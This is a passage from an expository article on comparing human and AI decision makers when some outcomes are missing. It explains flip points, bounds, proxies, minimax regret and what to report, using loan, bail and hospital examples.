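Suppose that 40% of tested patients whose records match those of the 60 were ill. With Γ = 1, 24 of the 60 are ill and the doctor leads by 2.2 points. The lead disappears if 35 (58%) are ill, so the ranking flips at Γ ≈ 1.46. For the AI to be the better tester, the patients the doctor passed over would have to be almost one and a half times as likely to be ill as similar patients the doctor tested. If the doctor notices anything useful about patients, those passed over should instead be less likely to be ill. The flip point is therefore fairly good evidence for the doctor, even though the range of −5 to +7 doesn't settle the ranking by itself.

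Rambachan and colleagues applied the idea to 372,346 applications for personal loans at Commonwealth Bank in Australia. About a third ended in a loan, and the researchers could observe defaults only for those. A risk score's average squared error was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for those with above-median incomes. The researchers then let the default rate among unfunded applicants rise above the rate among similar funded ones. The two groups' ranges of possible error first overlapped at Γ = 1.69. Below that value, unrecorded information can't account for the gap. Above it, the gap disappears only if such information made a large difference in one income group and little in the other.

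A flip point applies only to the measure it was calculated for. When Rambachan and colleagues instead measured how well the score ranked applicants by risk, there was hardly any gap between the income groups, and Γ = 1.25 was enough to remove it. The flip point also depends on the method of calculation. In simulated data, Guerdan and colleagues could be sure which policy found more of the positive cases up to a value of 2.3 with direct bounds, but only up to 1.4 with separate bounds.

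The same reasoning applies to reviewers' verdicts. In the log of 1,000 cases, 60% of the decided departures were justified. The table shows the results if the justified share of the 50 undecidable departures may be up to Γ times higher or lower than 60%.

| Largest factor allowed | Justified among the 50 | Human minus AI, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | +2.0 |
| 1.2 | 25 to 36 | +1.0 to +3.2 |
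| 1.5 | 20 to 45 | 0 to +5.0 |
| 2 | 15 to 50 | −1.0 to +6.0 |
| No limit | 0 to 50 | −4.0 to +6.0 |

The human loses the lead only if undecidable departures were justified two-thirds as often as the decided ones, or less. Whether a rate that low is plausible depends on why reviewers couldn't decide. If the typical undecidable case is a chart with no reason in it, at a hospital where doctors usually give reasons, a rate of 40% or lower would not be surprising. If it is a takeover that the camera missed because it was pointing the wrong way, the missing evidence has nothing to do with the driver's judgment, and 60% is a reasonable guess. The data don't determine Γ, so the evaluator has to argue for a value or leave the choice to the reader.

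### What narrows the bounds

If a hospital manager finds "between −4 and +6" uninformative, it is better to look for evidence that narrows the range than to report a single number. A single number would be easier to use, but it would depend on a hidden assumption about the 50 cases.

The most direct way to narrow the range is to settle more cases, since each undecidable departure that reviewers resolve narrows it by 0.2 points. If reviewers interviewed the doctors and settled 30 of the 50, finding 18 justified and 12 mistaken, the range would shrink to between −0.4 and +3.6. Reviewers can stop once they have found 51 justified departures, because the human is then ahead however the remaining cases turn out.

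When the true outcome is missing, a later outcome can serve as a *proxy* for it. Rambachan and colleagues show how to use one, assuming it matches the true outcome equally often among people the human acted on and people the human passed over. Suppose that among tested patients, whether they have an adverse event within 30 days matches the test result 90% of the time, and that 5% of similar untested patients have such an event. Then between 5% and 15% of those untested patients are ill. Without the proxy, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The assumption of equal accuracy may fail because tested patients who are ill get treatment, which prevents some adverse events, so the proxy may match less often among them.

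Quasi-random assignment also helps, as it did for the bail judges. In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2025) ask when it can give an exact answer instead of a range. Roughly, it can when switching judges changes risky and safe defendants' chances of release by the same amount. The failure rate among all defendants then equals the rate among the extra people a lenient judge releases. Chen and colleagues consider this condition too strong for most uses, and the earlier example of two judges supports their view. The lenient judge released 30 more defendants per 100 than the strict one and had 9 more failures to appear, so the formula gives an overall rate of 30%. But we know from the lenient judge's own record that the rate was at most 28%, so the exact answer is wrong and falls outside the correct range.

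A new experiment can test whether AI advice changes a person's error rate, even when some individual errors can't be identified. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge deciding on bail saw a risk-scoring system's recommendation in a random selection of cases. A decision counted as wrong if it imposed cash bail on someone who would have behaved well without it, or released without cash bail someone who then misbehaved. Nobody knows how many people given cash bail would have behaved well without it. But because the cases were selected at random, the share of all defendants who would have behaved well without cash bail should be the same with and without the recommendation, so it cancels when the two sets of cases are compared. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the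 judge's error rate.

The trial never let the system decide alone, so that comparison needs bounds. The judge and the system disagreed in 284 of the 943 cases where the judge didn't see the recommendation. In 195 of these, the judge required no cash bail and the system would have required it, and the defendants' later behaviour is on record. In the other 89, the judge imposed cash bail and the system would not have, so there is no record of how the defendants would have behaved without it. By a rough calculation, if fewer than about 27% of the 195 misbehaved, the judge made fewer errors than the system even if none of the 89 would have misbehaved.

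Ben-Michael and colleagues' own bounds, which also account for sampling error, show that the system alone would have made more errors than the judge in predicting both missed court dates and new violent crime. This comparison gives a needless demand for bail the same weight as a failure to predict a missed court date or violent crime. Because violent crime is rare, a system that recommends cash bail more often than the judge will tend to score worse under this weighting. Someone who thinks one violent crime is far worse than one needless demand for bail could still prefer the system.

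### Deciding while the range is still wide

A decision maker may be able to act on a range without knowing every missing value. This is simplest when one side wins even under the assumptions least favorable to it. If reviewers had found 55 departures justified, 15 mistaken and 30 undecidable, the human would score 95.5% and the AI 94.5% even if the AI were right in all 30 undecidable cases.

Liu and colleagues turn this into a general test of whether an existing algorithm could be replaced by one that is more accurate for both of two groups of people and no less fair. Fairness here means that the groups get the favourable decision at similar rates. They prove that it is enough to assume the existing algorithm was right in every case with a missing outcome, so there is no need to check other ways of filling in those outcomes.

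A missing outcome affects the comparison only where the two algorithms disagree, and the worst case for the alternative is that every such outcome favors the existing algorithm. An alternative that still performs better in that case must therefore perform better whatever the missing outcomes are. If any such alternative exists, the method also constructs the one with the largest guaranteed improvement.

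The result holds for yes-or-no outcomes and decisions when accuracy is measured by the share of errors. It still holds if the people who made the past decisions knew more than the record shows. But the policy being challenged must be an algorithm that uses only the record, so a hospital can't use the theorem to decide whether to replace its doctors. Liu and colleagues have not yet published an application to real data.

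A decision maker may also not need to know whether the human or the AI is more accurate. Suppose the AI would save doctors enough time that the hospital would accept a loss of up to 7 points of accuracy. The doctors' lead is at most 6 points, so the hospital can adopt the AI. If the hospital would accept a loss of only 3 points, the same range isn't enough to decide whether to adopt it.

When the range leaves the question open, decision theorists often use *regret*, which *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) defines as the welfare lost by not choosing the better policy. In the log of 1,000 cases, the AI could be better by at most 4 points and the human by at most 6, so choosing the human loses at most 4 points and choosing the AI loses at most 6. The *minimax regret* rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is the human. *Producing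 Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) suggests treating this worst case as the most a policymaker might have to pay to compensate people for wrong decisions.

The hospital could reduce the largest regret further by splitting the cases. If it randomly sends 60% of cases to the human and 40% to the AI, it loses at most 2.4 points, whether the human or the AI is better. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that when the missing information is severe enough, every minimax-regret rule in the class of problems they study sometimes randomises. A random split would also produce the evidence that the old log lacked. But patients may not accept it, it may be illegal in a court, and a hospital would still need safeguards for the cases sent to the AI.

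Minimax regret gives full weight to extreme possibilities that may be far-fetched. The alternative is to assign each possibility a probability and choose the option that does better on average. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, Feller and colleagues, 2018) does this for bail decisions. The researchers model what judges might have seen, such as a defendant's demeanour, and average over how strongly it could have affected both the decision and the outcome. In simulations based on real cases, their estimates came close to the true effects of a new policy.

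Averages of this kind are only as reliable as the probabilities used to compute them. Someone who expects 30% of the undecidable departures to be justified will choose the AI, while someone who expects 50% will choose the human. An evaluator who uses this approach should also report the bounds, so that readers can tell how much of the answer came from the data.

### What to report

A reader needs six things to check a comparison or redo it under other assumptions. The right-hand column lists them for the log of 1,000 cases, assuming it came from a hospital.

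| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What each side saw | The AI read the coded chart. The doctor also read the notes and met the patient. |
| Number of departures | 100 of 1,000 cases, all reviewed. If reviewers read only a sample, give its size and how they drew it. |
| Share explained | Reviewers decided 50 of the 100, with 30 justified and 20 mistaken. Give their agreement before discussion. |
| Scoring policy | Bounds, with both kinds of error weighted equally. Dropping the undecidable cases would give the human 97.9% and the AI 96.8%. |
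| Bounds | The human's score minus the AI's is between −4.0 and +6.0 points, before allowing for sampling error or wrong verdicts. |
| Flip point | The AI moves ahead if fewer than 20 of the 50 undecidable departures were justified, which means a rate less than two-thirds of that among the decided ones. |
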